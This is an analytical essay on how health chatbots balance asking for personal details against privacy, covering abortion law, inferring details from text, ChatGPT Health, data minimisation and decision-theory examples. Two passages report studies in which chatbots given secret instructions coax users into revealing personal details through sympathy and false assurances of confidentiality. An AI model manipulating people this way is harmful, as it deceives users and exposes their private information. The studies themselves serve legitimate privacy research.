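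The objection is largely right, and it weakens the case for comprehensive answers. If asking the question is already dangerous for the girl, an answer that covers every group spares her only the added risk of answering follow-up questions. It doesn't help the woman who told Kaleva and colleagues that she never asked about miscarriage because she didn't want to share it. She would need a chatbot that doesn't store her question or doesn't link it to her.

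The extra risk depends on what the reader already knows.

| Who reads the chat | What the question alone reveals | What "16" and "Idaho" add |
|---|---|---|
| A parent with her phone | She may be pregnant | Nothing |
| Police with her phone | The same, in her own words | Little, since they can check both elsewhere |
| Police who ask a company for everyone with a similar question | She is one of a great many | A way to pick out people covered by one state's law |
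| A company that buys the chats with the accounts | A private matter linked to an email address | An age, which would help her only if a court excluded minors' chats |
| A stranger who sees the text without the account | Almost nothing about who she is | Little, unless she also names her town or school |

The last row is based on a simple calculation. Girls aged 16 make up about 0.7% of Idaho's population, so a town of 2,000 has around 14 of them. Anyone there who read that a 16-year-old girl from the town had asked about abortion could probably guess who she was. Very few health questions require the name of a town, so a chatbot that needs to know which law applies should ask only for the state.

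A user's location matters most when it determines whether anyone has broken the law. The Marshall Project (2025) contrasts California, which changed its law after two prosecutions to avoid punishing people who lose a pregnancy, with Georgia, where police arrested a woman after a miscarriage in March 2025 for concealing a dead body. Prosecutors dropped the case within weeks. The same account of a miscarriage could lead to an arrest in one state but not the other. However, the company running the chatbot can usually estimate a user's state from her IP address, so asking her mostly confirms information it already has.

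Other follow-up questions are riskier than those about age or state. A good doctor would ask the girl how many weeks pregnant she is, because the safe options depend on it, but in Nebraska the number of weeks also made the abortion illegal. Asking a frightened teenager whether anyone is helping her is kind, but under Idaho's 2023 law her reply could incriminate her sister. If the sister asks the chatbot herself and mentions the girl's age, the drive to Oregon and the need to keep it from their parents, her messages contain most of the evidence against her.

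### What people fear and what they reveal

In *Acceptability and Use of Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Chatbots*, Threats and Gray (2025) surveyed 285 lesbian, bisexual and queer women of colour in the US. Of these, 154 (54%) had concerns about getting sexual and reproductive health information from a chatbot, compared with 48% for mobile apps. Some feared that others would get hold of their data. "Don't want my STD treatment showing up in ads on my phone now," one wrote. Others expected a chatbot to lack empathy or stop working. The survey doesn't give a separate figure for privacy concerns.

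About 80% of the same women would be comfortable using a chatbot to assess their risk of sexually transmitted infections, but only 48% would be comfortable using one to assess their risk of cervical cancer. The survey ran from November 2020 to March 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and only 18% of the women had ever used a chatbot for this kind of information, so most were judging something they hadn't tried. The researchers recruited them through social media and community groups, so the percentages may not hold for similar women elsewhere.

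Zhan and colleagues studied how people respond when a chatbot asks for personal information. They randomly assigned 502 people to chat with one of 12 chatbots, which combined three models with four sets of instructions. One set was ordinary. The other three told the chatbot to collect personal information by asking outright, by helping first and then asking, or by offering sympathy, short stories about other people and assurances of confidentiality. Participants thought they were only trying out a chatbot, and learned the real purpose afterwards.

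More than 90% of people who used a chatbot designed to collect personal information gave it some. When the researchers used a form instead and promised a more personalised chat in return, 24% gave any. People most often shared their age, hobbies and country, and shared health conditions less often. The two blunter chatbots collected the most, but people found their questions irrelevant and risky. The sympathetic chatbot collected less than those two but far more than the ordinary chatbot, and people trusted it as much as the ordinary one.

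The participants were paid, had no secret at stake, and talked to chatbots that were instructed to pry. A health chatbot that asks one relevant question isn't doing the same thing. But the experiment supports premise 2, that asking leads people to reveal details, and it shows that abuse takes little effort, since the researchers needed only written instructions. OpenAI's store alone offers more than three million custom chatbots made by people outside the company, and a girl who picks one called something like "Teen Health Friend" may not know who wrote its instructions.

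Some participants lied to protect their privacy. Zhan and colleagues compared what people told the chatbots with the profiles they had given the recruitment site, and confirmed 40 cases of false details. Of these, 33 involved one of the two blunt chatbots. Lying can make a health answer wrong. For example, a 16-year-old who tells the chatbot she is 18 will get the consent rules for adults.

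## What a chatbot can know without asking

A 16-year-old who tells a chatbot she is 18 may not fool the company that runs it. The company may have the age she gave when she signed up, a rough location from her network address, and months of her earlier chats, many of them about homework. Asking for personal details does lead users to reveal them (premise 2 of the privacy argument), but a company can learn many of the same details without asking.

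A detail the company holds, such as a stored location, affects the answer only if the software adds it to the model's input.

### Account, location and memory

An account usually includes an email address and a self-reported age, which may be wrong. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe a security history, added in September 2026, that shows the time, device and approximate location of each sign-in. Since August, ChatGPT has also been better at determining the user's local time. Local time does little to narrow down which abortion law applies, because Mountain Time is used in both Idaho, which bans almost all abortions, and Colorado, which allows them.

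Near a state border, a small error in locating a network address can reverse the answer to a question about abortion law. Lewiston, Idaho, is across the Snake River from Clarkston, Washington, and Washington, unlike Idaho, allows abortion until viability. A chatbot that placed a Lewiston girl in Clarkston would describe the wrong state's law. Even a correct location can mislead the chatbot if a mother in Washington is asking about a daughter at college in Idaho.

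Memory can supply details that are much more personal. If a user leaves it on, ChatGPT can save facts from one conversation and use them in later ones. These facts can go out of date. A woman who mentioned in March that she was pregnant might still get advice for pregnant women in June, after a miscarriage she never told the chatbot about.

Users can turn memory off or open a temporary chat, which doesn't use or create memories by default. Since October they can also hide selected chats behind a PIN. This might stop a parent from reading those chats on an unlocked phone, but it doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps them or whether it may train on them.

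### Estimating age

In January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* announced a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. The system bases its estimate on how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active, how they use it over time and any age they have given, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI adds age prediction to ChatGPT to strengthen teen safety*. Accounts that seem to belong to minors get extra restrictions on content such as graphic violence and sexual role-play.

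When OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age, it gives them the under-18 version of ChatGPT, as it explains in Better Internet for Kids' *About our SID activities*. Adults can verify their age to remove the restrictions. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* warns that the age estimate can change, so an adult may lose the adult version after months of using it. Minors can also lose the teen protections by mistake, and OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* includes instructions for them.

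An age estimate that only separates minors from adults is too coarse for most health questions. A consent law may treat a 13-year-old differently from a 16-year-old, and the advice about pills containing oestrogen changes for smokers at 35.

### Guessing from the way people write

Someone who complains online about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work probably lives in Melbourne, which is known for this traffic manoeuvre. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce the first large test of whether language models can infer personal details from ordinary text.

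Researchers took 520 public Reddit profiles, containing 5,814 comments, and worked out by hand what they could about each writer's age, sex, location, birthplace, education, job, income and relationship status. They then gave the comments to nine models and asked for three guesses at each detail. The best model, GPT-4, matched their answer with its first guess 85.5% of the time. It scored 97.8% for sex, 86.2% for location and 78.3% for age.

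Staab and colleagues chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, and scored only the details they were fairly sure of, which were 1,066 of a possible 4,160 (eight for each profile), or about a quarter. These figures therefore don't mean that GPT-4 could locate 86% of Reddit users. The "correct" answers were also the researchers' own judgements, which the Reddit users hadn't confirmed.

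Staab and colleagues used a commercial tool to delete places, ages, dates, organisations and similar details from the comments. GPT-4 still inferred the location correctly about 55% of the time, partly from regional phrases.

They also tested whether a chatbot could lead someone to give such clues. One copy of GPT-4 played a friendly chatbot with secret instructions to find out a user's age, sex and location. Another played users told not to reveal them. Across 224 conversations, the first copy guessed 59.2% of these details correctly. Real people may behave differently, but the result suggests that a chatbot can learn personal details without asking questions the user would recognise as prying.

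Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated facts such as their age, gender or religion, then had Llama-3.3-70B, a model from 2024, guess each person's country, gender and age group from the rest. They checked the guesses against what people had reported about themselves. The percentages below come from combining their results for each group.

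| | Correct guesses by the model | Correct if it always guessed the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 81% | 43% (India) |
| Gender | 76% | 66% (men) |
| Age group | 52% | 40% (25 to 34) |

When the model got someone's country or gender right, the first 5% of their history was typically enough. Clues that the filter missed may partly explain the result for country. The filter looked for statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity, so it could have left in the names of cities and currencies. A history written in Portuguese also points to Brazil, whatever its subject.

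The model's errors followed stereotypes. It correctly identified 89% of men but only 50% of women, and it put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group. It also mistook many Nigerians and Pakistanis for Americans or Britons. When explaining its guesses, it treated technical questions as a sign that the user was a man, fluent English as a sign that the user was American, and contemporary interests as a sign that the user was young.

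Such mistakes could do harm in health advice. A chatbot might guess that a 47-year-old smoker is 30 because she often asks about 3D modelling software, and then suggest a pill containing oestrogen without warning her about smoking. Newer models may guess better, but they have far less information to guess from when given only one short question. Inference is therefore a bigger concern when a chatbot can draw on earlier chats.

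Many people protect themselves by leaving out personal details, as most of the women Kaleva and colleagues interviewed had done. This protects them less than it seems to, because people can reveal most facts without stating them. Before filtering, about a third of the 1.24 million messages in Zaman and Garimella's study contained personal information. Only 1.5% of those messages stated an age and 0.3% a gender.

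*Beyond PII* (2025) notes that people who try to edit sensitive details out of their messages often fail because the work is tedious. Browser extensions can highlight possible disclosures before the user sends a message. But *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable* (2026) points out that details from several chats can combine to reveal something the user doesn't expect. A woman who never says she is pregnant might ask about nausea in one chat, folic acid in another and maternity leave in a third, and none of those questions looks like a disclosure by itself.

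### Health in ChatGPT

Connected records replace much of this guesswork with facts. Health in ChatGPT lets users link medical records and device data to their accounts, which is nearly the opposite of the anonymous answers that Levy and colleagues wanted. OpenAI announced a small pilot on 7 January 2026 (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026) and launched the service to adults across the US on 23 July.

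Users can connect ChatGPT to Apple Health, the clinic chain One Medical and the laboratory testing company Function Health. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, they can also connect records from hospitals that use Epic or Oracle Health, two common record systems. In November OpenAI added Health Connect, the Android equivalent of Apple Health. Users can then correct the lists of their conditions and medicines and add their family history.

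The best argument for this design is that records contain facts people don't think to mention. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, said ChatGPT used her medical history to flag a risky antibiotic. Simo was promoting the product, but her example is plausible. If a woman's records list migraine with aura, ChatGPT could warn her about pills containing oestrogen without asking her anything.

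In the pilot, users had to go to a separate space to get the full benefit of their connected data, but more than 70% of health conversations among people with access took place elsewhere in ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that health questions come up during other tasks, such as choosing a restaurant with a food allergy in mind, so it let ChatGPT use connected data in any chat.

| | January pilot | July launch | Late November |
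|---|---|---|---|
| Where ChatGPT can use connected data | Only in the separate health space | In any chat | In any chat |
| Whether it asks before using the data in an answer | No | Yes, unless the user chooses to always allow it | Not by default |
| Whether OpenAI may train on chats that use the data | No | No | Depends on the user's settings |

For connections made since 14 September, ChatGPT by default uses health data without asking each time. It still asks before a sensitive action, such as emailing someone a training plan based on the user's health data. OpenAI justified the change by noting that more than 70% of Health users had already allowed this. That shows the permission prompts were unpopular, but the remaining users, fewer than 30%, may have valued them, and new users who want them now have to find the setting.

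OpenAI still promises not to train its main models on the synced records themselves or use them to target advertising. If a user disconnects a source, the company deletes that source's synced data within 30 days. But anything from the records that already appears in a conversation stays there until the user deletes the conversation. If ChatGPT had mentioned a past abortion while explaining a woman's records, that reply would stay in her chat history after she disconnected the hospital. ChatGPT can also create a memory from a conversation about a record, though it doesn't create one directly from the synced data.

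### Critics and safeguards

Critics objected as soon as the pilot began. EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026) quotes EPIC lawyer Sara Geoghegan, who said that little binds OpenAI besides its own promises. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* quotes Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, along with people who doubted that a chatbot should handle medical information at all. More recently, Austria (2026) argued in *If AI Reads Your Medical Record, It Should Show Its Work* that patients should decide which records a chatbot sees and that the chatbot should disclose what each answer is based on. The table lists these objections beside OpenAI's stated safeguards, some of which come from its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026).

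| Objection | OpenAI's response or safeguard |
|---|---|
| OpenAI can change its terms at any time (Geoghegan). | It publishes each new version of its notice and may tell users about important changes. |
| Each company sets its own rules for health data, and weak ones put people at risk (Crawford). | It encrypts connected data more heavily than other data, doesn't sell personal data, and checks requests to share health data with other apps. |
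| Courts and government agencies could obtain the data (Axios). | It offers no protection here, and says it may disclose data to meet legal obligations. |
| Chatbots tend to reinforce what users already believe (sceptics quoted by Axios). | It has worked with more than 260 doctors and tests its models against standards they wrote. |
| An answer can sound complete when the records behind it are not (Austria). | It warns that records may be incomplete or out of date, and tells users to check important details against the original. |

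Geoghegan's objection has held up best. In July OpenAI promised not to train on conversations that used connected data, whatever setting a user had chosen, and it repeated this on its help page in the autumn. But its notice, updated on 19 November, lets OpenAI use those conversations to improve its models if the user's settings allow it. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* tells users how to turn this off, but someone who connected her records in July because of the earlier promise now has to check a setting that didn't affect those chats before.

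Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI the day before the July launch and asked the court to pause the company's health products until independent auditors had examined them. He had survived a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs, after weeks of asking ChatGPT about his symptoms. According to his complaint, ChatGPT told him that a new tenderness was "not something dangerous". Winters had used an earlier version without connected records, so his case doesn't show whether records make such errors more or less likely.

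### Asking openly or using details silently

A chatbot that asks a woman which state she lives in gives her a chance to refuse or to ask why it matters. If it uses a stored location instead, she doesn't have to reveal anything new, but she may not realise that the answer depends on her location, and so have no reason to correct it if it is wrong. Standing access to health records has a similar drawback, because permission she gave in July for a question about cholesterol still applies when she asks about miscarriage in December, unless she remembers to change it.

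A chatbot that uses a health record without saying so can give a wrong answer if the record is outdated. Suppose a woman took a combined pill, which contains oestrogen and a progestogen, until she developed migraine with aura. An online clinic then switched her to norethindrone, a progestogen-only pill. She hasn't connected that clinic to ChatGPT, and her hospital record still lists the combined pill. One morning she asks, "I forgot last night's pill. Am I still protected?"

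If she were on the combined pill, she could usually take a single missed pill when she remembered and need no other protection. Timing matters much more with norethindrone. If she is more than three hours late, she needs to use condoms or avoid sex until she has taken it on time for two days in a row. A chatbot that relied on the hospital record without saying so would tell her she was protected, and she could become pregnant as a result.

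OpenAI warns that a medicine may stay listed after someone stops taking it, and users can mark it as no longer current. But a woman who has switched from a combined pill would have to think of updating her record before asking her question. If the chatbot asked which pill she takes, she could read the name on the packet. She would probably also notice the mistake if the reply began, "Your record lists a combined pill." An answer covering the main types of pill would work too, because the rules for them fit in a few sentences.

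An accurate record can cause the same mistake on a shared account. If the woman's 16-year-old daughter asked about a missed pill on the family laptop, ChatGPT might answer for her mother's pill and so reveal what her mother takes. The daughter's question would also stay in her mother's chat history. OpenAI says connected records are for the user's own health and recommends a separate account or project for anyone else's, but someone asking one urgent question on a shared laptop is unlikely to set up either.

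The simplest remedy is for a chatbot to say which personal details its answer depends on and where it got them, much as Austria proposes for medical records. Naming the pill would have let the woman correct her record. But naming a detail also puts it in the chat, where a parent or partner might read it. That usually matters little if the detail is the state where the user lives or an ordinary medicine. If it is a past abortion or a sexually transmitted infection, the chatbot should ask before using it, without naming it in the request.

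## How much personal detail an answer needs

A chatbot that needs to know which pill a woman takes doesn't need her date of birth. Under the principle of data minimisation, Article 5(1)(c) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose they are collected for.

The principle doesn't ban questions, because it requires data to be "adequate". UK law uses the same wording, and the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, takes it to mean enough data for the purpose. It warns that a company may hold inadequate data if it makes decisions about someone based on incomplete facts. A chatbot that recommends a pill without asking about migraines might be doing this. Its developers could avoid the need to ask by giving it a more modest purpose, such as explaining how the methods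 differ.

The word "necessary" rules out asking for everything. According to the ICO, a company must not collect data just in case it proves useful, and should collect a detail only from the people for whom it is relevant. One of its examples is a recruitment agency that asks every applicant about health conditions that matter only for certain manual jobs. A chatbot would similarly collect irrelevant details if it asked everyone about their sexual partners before answering a question about hay fever.

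*Principles of Data Protection*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, adds that a company should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve its purpose in another way. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR and rail transport* (2025) describes a ruling on this point. SNCF Connect, a French railway company, required customers to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when they bought tickets online. The court found that the company didn't need this information to sell a ticket, because it could address everyone in generic, inclusive wording. ECC Netherlands' *Court of Justice*, a summary for consumers, notes that gender might still be relevant for assigning compartments on a night train.

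A chatbot can give a comprehensive answer instead of asking for personal details, just as a company can use a generic greeting. If one answer serves both sexes equally well, a chatbot that requires the user's sex probably fails the test. If no readable answer could cover every case, asking may pass. Much also depends on the purpose the company chooses. "Answering this question" justifies far fewer details than "personal health coaching".

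### Coarse details and exact ones

People often give much more precise details than an answer needs. The CDC's contraception chart for clinicians grades each method from 1 (no restriction) to 4 (an unacceptable health risk) for people with various characteristics. Its age cut-offs are 18, 20, 40 and 45, plus 35 for smokers, so anyone using the chart needs to know only which of six age bands a person falls into, not their exact age.

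Age alone never raises a contraceptive method above grade 2, where the benefits generally outweigh the risks. For combined hormonal methods, such as pills containing oestrogen, smokers aged 35 or over get grade 3, or grade 4 if they smoke at least 15 cigarettes a day. Anyone who has migraine with aura also gets grade 4. "Do you smoke, and if so, are you 35 or over?" is therefore a better question than "How old are you?", and the reply reveals less about the user's age.

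More precise details also make it easier to work out who the user is. *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*, which the US health department (HHS) wrote for organisations that HIPAA covers, cites estimates that birth year, sex and the first three digits of a ZIP code single out about 0.04% of US residents, while a full birth date, sex and a five-digit ZIP code single out more than half. Under one of the methods HHS describes, an organisation can leave a patient's state and any age under 90 in a record if it removes names, places smaller than a state, exact dates and other identifiers.

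Identifying someone takes both details that single them out and a list of names to match those details against, such as a voter roll. HHS gives the example of a patient who can't be identified from a voter roll because they are too young to vote. The same would be true of a 16-year-old in Idaho. But HHS also lists email and IP addresses among the identifiers to remove, and a chatbot company usually has both. Giving a vague age therefore protects the girl only from someone who can see her messages but not her account information.

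Whether a question is optional also matters. SNCF Connect's customers couldn't buy a ticket without choosing a title. A chatbot could instead write, "Which state are you in? You can skip this, and I'll list the rule for every state." Users can freely skip a question only if they still get a usable answer, as with the provisional answers in Google's Wayfinding AI. Data minimisation applies to optional questions too, because the company still collects whatever people enter.

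### Removing details until the answer gets worse

Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2026), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, turned the principle into a calculation. For each sensitive word or phrase in a message, which they call a span, there are three choices: keep it, make it vaguer or remove it. The aim is to find the set of choices *a* that solves this problem:

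maximise Priv(τ(*x*; *a*)) subject to Util(R(F(τ(*x*; *a*)); *a*)) ≥ γ

Here *x* is the user's message and τ(*x*; *a*) is the message after the changes. F is the chatbot that replies to it. R replaces placeholders in the reply, such as "[NAME1]", with the original details. Priv measures privacy, Util measures the quality of the reply, and γ is the lowest acceptable quality. The goal is for the user to hide as much as possible while still getting a good enough answer. Zhou and colleagues set γ strictly, so that hiding details could not make the answer worse.

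Their search works like this:

1. GPT-4o marks the sensitive spans and writes a vaguer version of each, such as "a city in the U.S." for "New York".
2. The program tries removing each span by itself, then making it vaguer by itself. If both spoil the answer, it keeps that span permanently.
3. It applies the most private remaining choice to every other span and checks the chatbot's answer.
4. If the answer isn't good enough, the program restores one span by one step, from removed to vaguer or from vaguer to the original. It tries the most private untried version first.
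5. It stops at the first version that gets a good enough answer.

A small model picks the more private of two versions. Its choice matched that of human raters on 71% of test pairs, and on 89% of the pairs where at least four in five raters agreed with one another. For ordinary requests, GPT-4o checks whether the new answer covers everything important. For exam questions, the chatbot must choose the correct option five times in a row.

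Zhou and colleagues ran the search for nine models on 315 messages from real chats and 218 multiple-choice questions. Of the multiple-choice questions, 108 came from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and the rest were about law. The table shows what happened to the sensitive spans for four of the models, all from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Real chats: kept | Real chats: made vaguer | Real chats: removed | Exam questions: kept | Exam questions: made vaguer | Exam questions: removed |
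|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 69.7% | 11.0% | 19.3% | 56.2% | 11.7% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.1% | 12.0% | 69.9% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 91.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.0% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 0.9% | 1.9% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 | 5.7% | 8.6% | 85.7% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 97.1% |

GPT-5 could do without most of the personal details people gave it, while the smallest model needed most of them. But removing every detail often spoiled the answer.

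People also noticed small losses in quality. In a separate test, 90 people compared answers to full and edited messages. When the edited message had to earn full marks from GPT-4o, they preferred the answer to the full message in 33% of judgements and the answer to the edited message in 31%. When the edited message could lose one mark out of ten, the figures were 43% and 27%.

Models were poor at predicting which details they could do without. On the medical questions, the search removed 941 of 976 spans for GPT-5. When the researchers asked GPT-5 what to remove, it marked 533 spans for removal and most of the others for vaguer wording. Dropping one clause from the instructions raised the number removed to 808, so the size of the gap depends partly on wording. Still, developers can't assume that a chatbot told to ask only for the details it needs will identify them correctly.

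In the real chats, the hidden details were mostly names, places, organisations and dates, but in MedQA they were mainly age, sex and health information, all of which Zhou and colleagues counted as sensitive. The models could often choose the correct option without the patient's age or sex, which might suggest that these two details rarely matter to a medical answer.

But these questions were unusually easy. Zhou and colleagues kept a question only if all nine models, including the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B, answered it correctly five times with the full text. They also warn that models may have seen test questions during training. Multiple-choice questions also have a fixed answer and a short list of options, so a model can more easily answer them when a fact is missing.

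The test also removed details from messages that already contained them, whereas the people in Levy and colleagues' scenario leave details out from the start. An exam case usually includes several clues that point to the same diagnosis, so removing the patient's age may do no harm. But a user who asks "I smoke. Can I take the combined pill?" gives no clue to whether they are 30 or 40, and the advice depends on their age. The study is good evidence that people tell chatbots more than they need to, but it only weakly supports conclusions about whether a chatbot should ask for details they haven't given.

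### Assuming, covering or asking

Zhou and colleagues' formula does not weigh answer quality against privacy. If mentioning a past abortion improved an answer even slightly, the strict version would keep it in the message. A chatbot deciding whether to ask about something so sensitive should compare the improvement with the privacy the user would give up by replying.

In decision theory, the value of information is how much learning something is expected to improve a decision. *Value of Information* (2026) turns this into a rule for AI agents. The agent estimates how much better its decision would be, on average, after hearing the reply to each possible question, and subtracts a fixed penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest result, or none if no result is above zero. For health questions, the penalty should reflect the risk of disclosing personal details as well as the user's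 time, so it would vary by question.

The following example illustrates the comparison with **invented numbers**, and its units have no meaning outside the example. Suppose 90% of people who ask why their yeast infection keeps returning are women. Suppose also that an answer meant for the other sex places a burden of 10 units on the user, while an answer covering both sexes places a burden of 0.5 units on every user in extra reading. Let *d* be the burden of asking for the user's sex, including effort and disclosure.

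- Assuming that the user is a woman costs 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 on average.
- Covering both sexes costs 0.5.
- Asking costs *d*.

Covering both men and women in the answer is better than assuming the asker is a woman, and asking is best only if *d* is below 0.5. Assuming would beat covering both only if more than 95% of askers were women. Even then, it would be unfair in a way the average doesn't show, because all of the harm from the assumption would fall on men.

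The result may change when an answer has 50 branches. Suppose the question is whether a minor needs a parent's consent for an IUD, and the answer has a separate entry for each state. Finding the right entry carries a penalty of 1.5, and one reader in 20 picks the wrong one, which adds 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the total penalty for covering every state is 2.0. If the most common rule applies to only 40% of askers, the penalty for assuming it is 0.6 × 10 = 6.0. Asking for the state is then best whenever *d* is below 2.0. Asking for a street address would give the same answer with a higher penalty.

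Asking can also be better because some users won't realise that a warning applies to them. Suppose 5% of women who ask about the pill have migraine with aura, and the harm of missing it is scored at 100 because of the risk of stroke. Ignoring the possibility gives an expected harm of 5.0. If the chatbot lists warnings instead, and a fifth of the women with aura don't recognise themselves in the list, the expected harm is 0.01 × 100 = 1.0. Adding 0.5 for the burden of reading the list brings the total to 1.5. If a direct question misses only a tenth of the women with aura, the total is 0.5 plus *d*, the burden of asking, so asking is better than listing warnings when *d* is below 1.0.

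| Question | Assume the likeliest case | Cover every case | Ask | Asking is best if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why does my yeast infection keep returning? | 1.0 | 0.5 | *d* | *d* is below 0.5 |
| Do I need a parent's consent for an IUD? | 6.0 | 2.0 | *d* | *d* is below 2.0 |
| Can I take the combined pill? | 5.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 + *d* | *d* is below 1.0 |

The most uncertain number is *d*, which varies enormously between people. Suppose that the burden of naming a state is 0.1 for 97% of users but 100 for the other 3%, who have good reason to fear the police or their families. The average burden is about 3.1, so a chatbot that requires an answer does worse than one that lists every state. If the question is optional and all of the 3% skip it and read the list, the average falls to about 0.16.

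That result depends on people knowing when to skip the question. With these numbers, listing every state is better if more than about 63% of the vulnerable users reply anyway. That could happen, since more than 90% of the people who talked to Zhan and colleagues' prying chatbots revealed something about themselves. A chatbot that lets people skip the question should therefore also explain the risk of answering, at least on topics such as abortion.

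*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) also starts from the value of information, and examines how to train assistants to ask questions within the effort a user chooses to spend. Developers could let users limit disclosure in a similar way, for instance by allowing questions about medicines but not about pregnancies.

The harm from a wrong assumption also depends on whether the user can spot it. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that estimates the value of each question before asking it. When users could easily correct it afterwards, it estimated that asking first wasn't always worthwhile. A man who gets an answer about vaginal infections can write back that he is a man, so 10 units may overstate the harm in his case. But a woman who doesn't know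 that her headaches are relevant has no reason to mention them.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer clarifying questions as their reasoning effort increased. More reasoning helped models recognise incomplete medical cases in Watanabe and colleagues' tests, but it doesn't necessarily make them more likely to ask for the missing details.

### Making a reply less risky

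Anything that lowers *d* strengthens the case for asking. One way to lower it is to remove identifying details on the user's own device before a message reaches the company. Zhou and colleagues' search can't do this yet, because it compares each new answer with the chatbot's answer to the full message, or with the known answer to an exam question. They suggest using the search's results to train a small model that would run on the device and choose what to hide.

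In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) released a simpler tool, Privacy Filter, which developers can build into their products. It is small enough to run on a laptop or in a web browser. It looks for eight kinds of information: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates that identify someone, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. None of these covers age in years, sex or illness, so the filter should leave most medically relevant details in place.

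On a general benchmark, OpenAI's Privacy Filter caught 98% of the personal information, and 94% of what it flagged was personal. On a set of invented medical consultations and legal questions, it caught 80%, and only 41% of what it flagged counted as personal. Part of this gap comes from the dataset, which counts only the asker's own details as personal and contains unusual account numbers. After further training on a tenth of the dataset's training examples, both figures rose to about 96%. The filter also depends on context. In another test on invented text, it caught 89% of private dates when a phrase before the date explained what it was, but 22% when there was no such clue. OpenAI says the filter "is not an anonymization tool".

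Suppose the girl in Idaho writes, "I'm Emma, I'm 16 and pregnant, and my sister Kate is driving me to Oregon." The filter should remove both names, but it isn't designed to remove her age, the pregnancy or her sister's role, which are the facts a prosecutor would want. If she is signed in, her account can still identify her.

Removing a detail seems to hide it better than making it vaguer. Zhou and colleagues had two other models try to guess the hidden details from the edited messages. Depending on the dataset, the guesses were right for 3% to 8% of removed details and 6% to 15% of those made vaguer. In Staab and colleagues' test, GPT-4 guessed locations correctly far more often from edited Reddit comments, but it had each person's collected comments. Zhou and colleagues used single messages, so a filter probably protects a single question better than a long history.

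Temporary chats and models that run on the user's device protect against different people.

| Measure | Parent who opens the app later | Court order to the chatbot company | Stranger who obtains the company's copy of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing names and contact details | Doesn't help | Helps little if the user is signed in | Makes it harder to tell who wrote it |
| Temporary chat | Helps if the chat is closed | Helps only once the company has deleted its copy | Helps only once the company has deleted its copy |
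| Model on the user's device | Doesn't help if the app saves the chat | The company has no chat to hand over | The company has no copy to lose |

Running the model on the user's device best protects their details from the company, but a model small enough for a phone generally has less knowledge than the largest models. Zhou and colleagues' smallest model also needed most of the details in a message to perform at its best. They consider this acceptable because details that stay on the device are less likely to leak. If the model looks something up, however, it has to send a query off the device, and a search for "Idaho abortion law under 18" reveals much of what the user wanted to hide.

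An app could also shorten comprehensive answers on the user's device. The company's model would write a labelled entry for each state, and the app would display only the entry for the state saved on the user's phone. The user would get a short answer without telling the company where she lives, though the company might still estimate her location from her IP address. This would work well for a few stable details, such as state and age band, but not for an unexplained symptom.

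## Facts that change after a model is trained

An app that shows a girl only the entry for her own state will mislead her if that entry is two years old. The retrieval argument starts from the same problem. Some correct answers change after a model is trained (premise 1), but the model's internal knowledge doesn't (premise 2). How much this matters depends on the kind of fact.

| Kind of fact | How often it changes | Example |
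|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | Almost never | An IUD sits inside the womb. |
| Clinical guidelines | Every few years | The CDC revised its contraception chart for clinicians in 2016 and again in 2024. |
| Drug warnings | Rarely for any one drug, but at any time | In November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it would remove long-standing warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from hormone treatments for menopause. |
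| Clinic services | From one week to the next | A clinic stops fitting IUDs because its only trained nurse has left. |
| State law | On dates set in advance, and whenever a court rules | A Texas law on mailed abortion pills took effect on 4 December 2025. |

An old medical answer is often still right, or wrong but does little harm. The FDA approved the Mirena IUD for five years' use in 2000 and has allowed eight since 2022, so a model that still says five would lead some women to have it replaced sooner than they need to. An old answer about the law can do more harm, because it can send someone to a clinic that has to turn her away.

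Clinics can also change what they do when the relevant law hasn't changed. *Minors’ Ability to Consent to Contraception and Abortion Services* (Felix, Sobel and Salganicoff, 2025) reports that public clinics in Tennessee stopped giving minors birth control without a parent's consent after a law on parents' rights passed in 2024. The law made an exception for care that minors could already consent to under another statute. The clinics started providing birth control without parental consent again in September, about two months later, once they had learned that the exception covered it. A chatbot that relied on the statutes that summer would have described the law correctly but sent girls to clinics that refused them.

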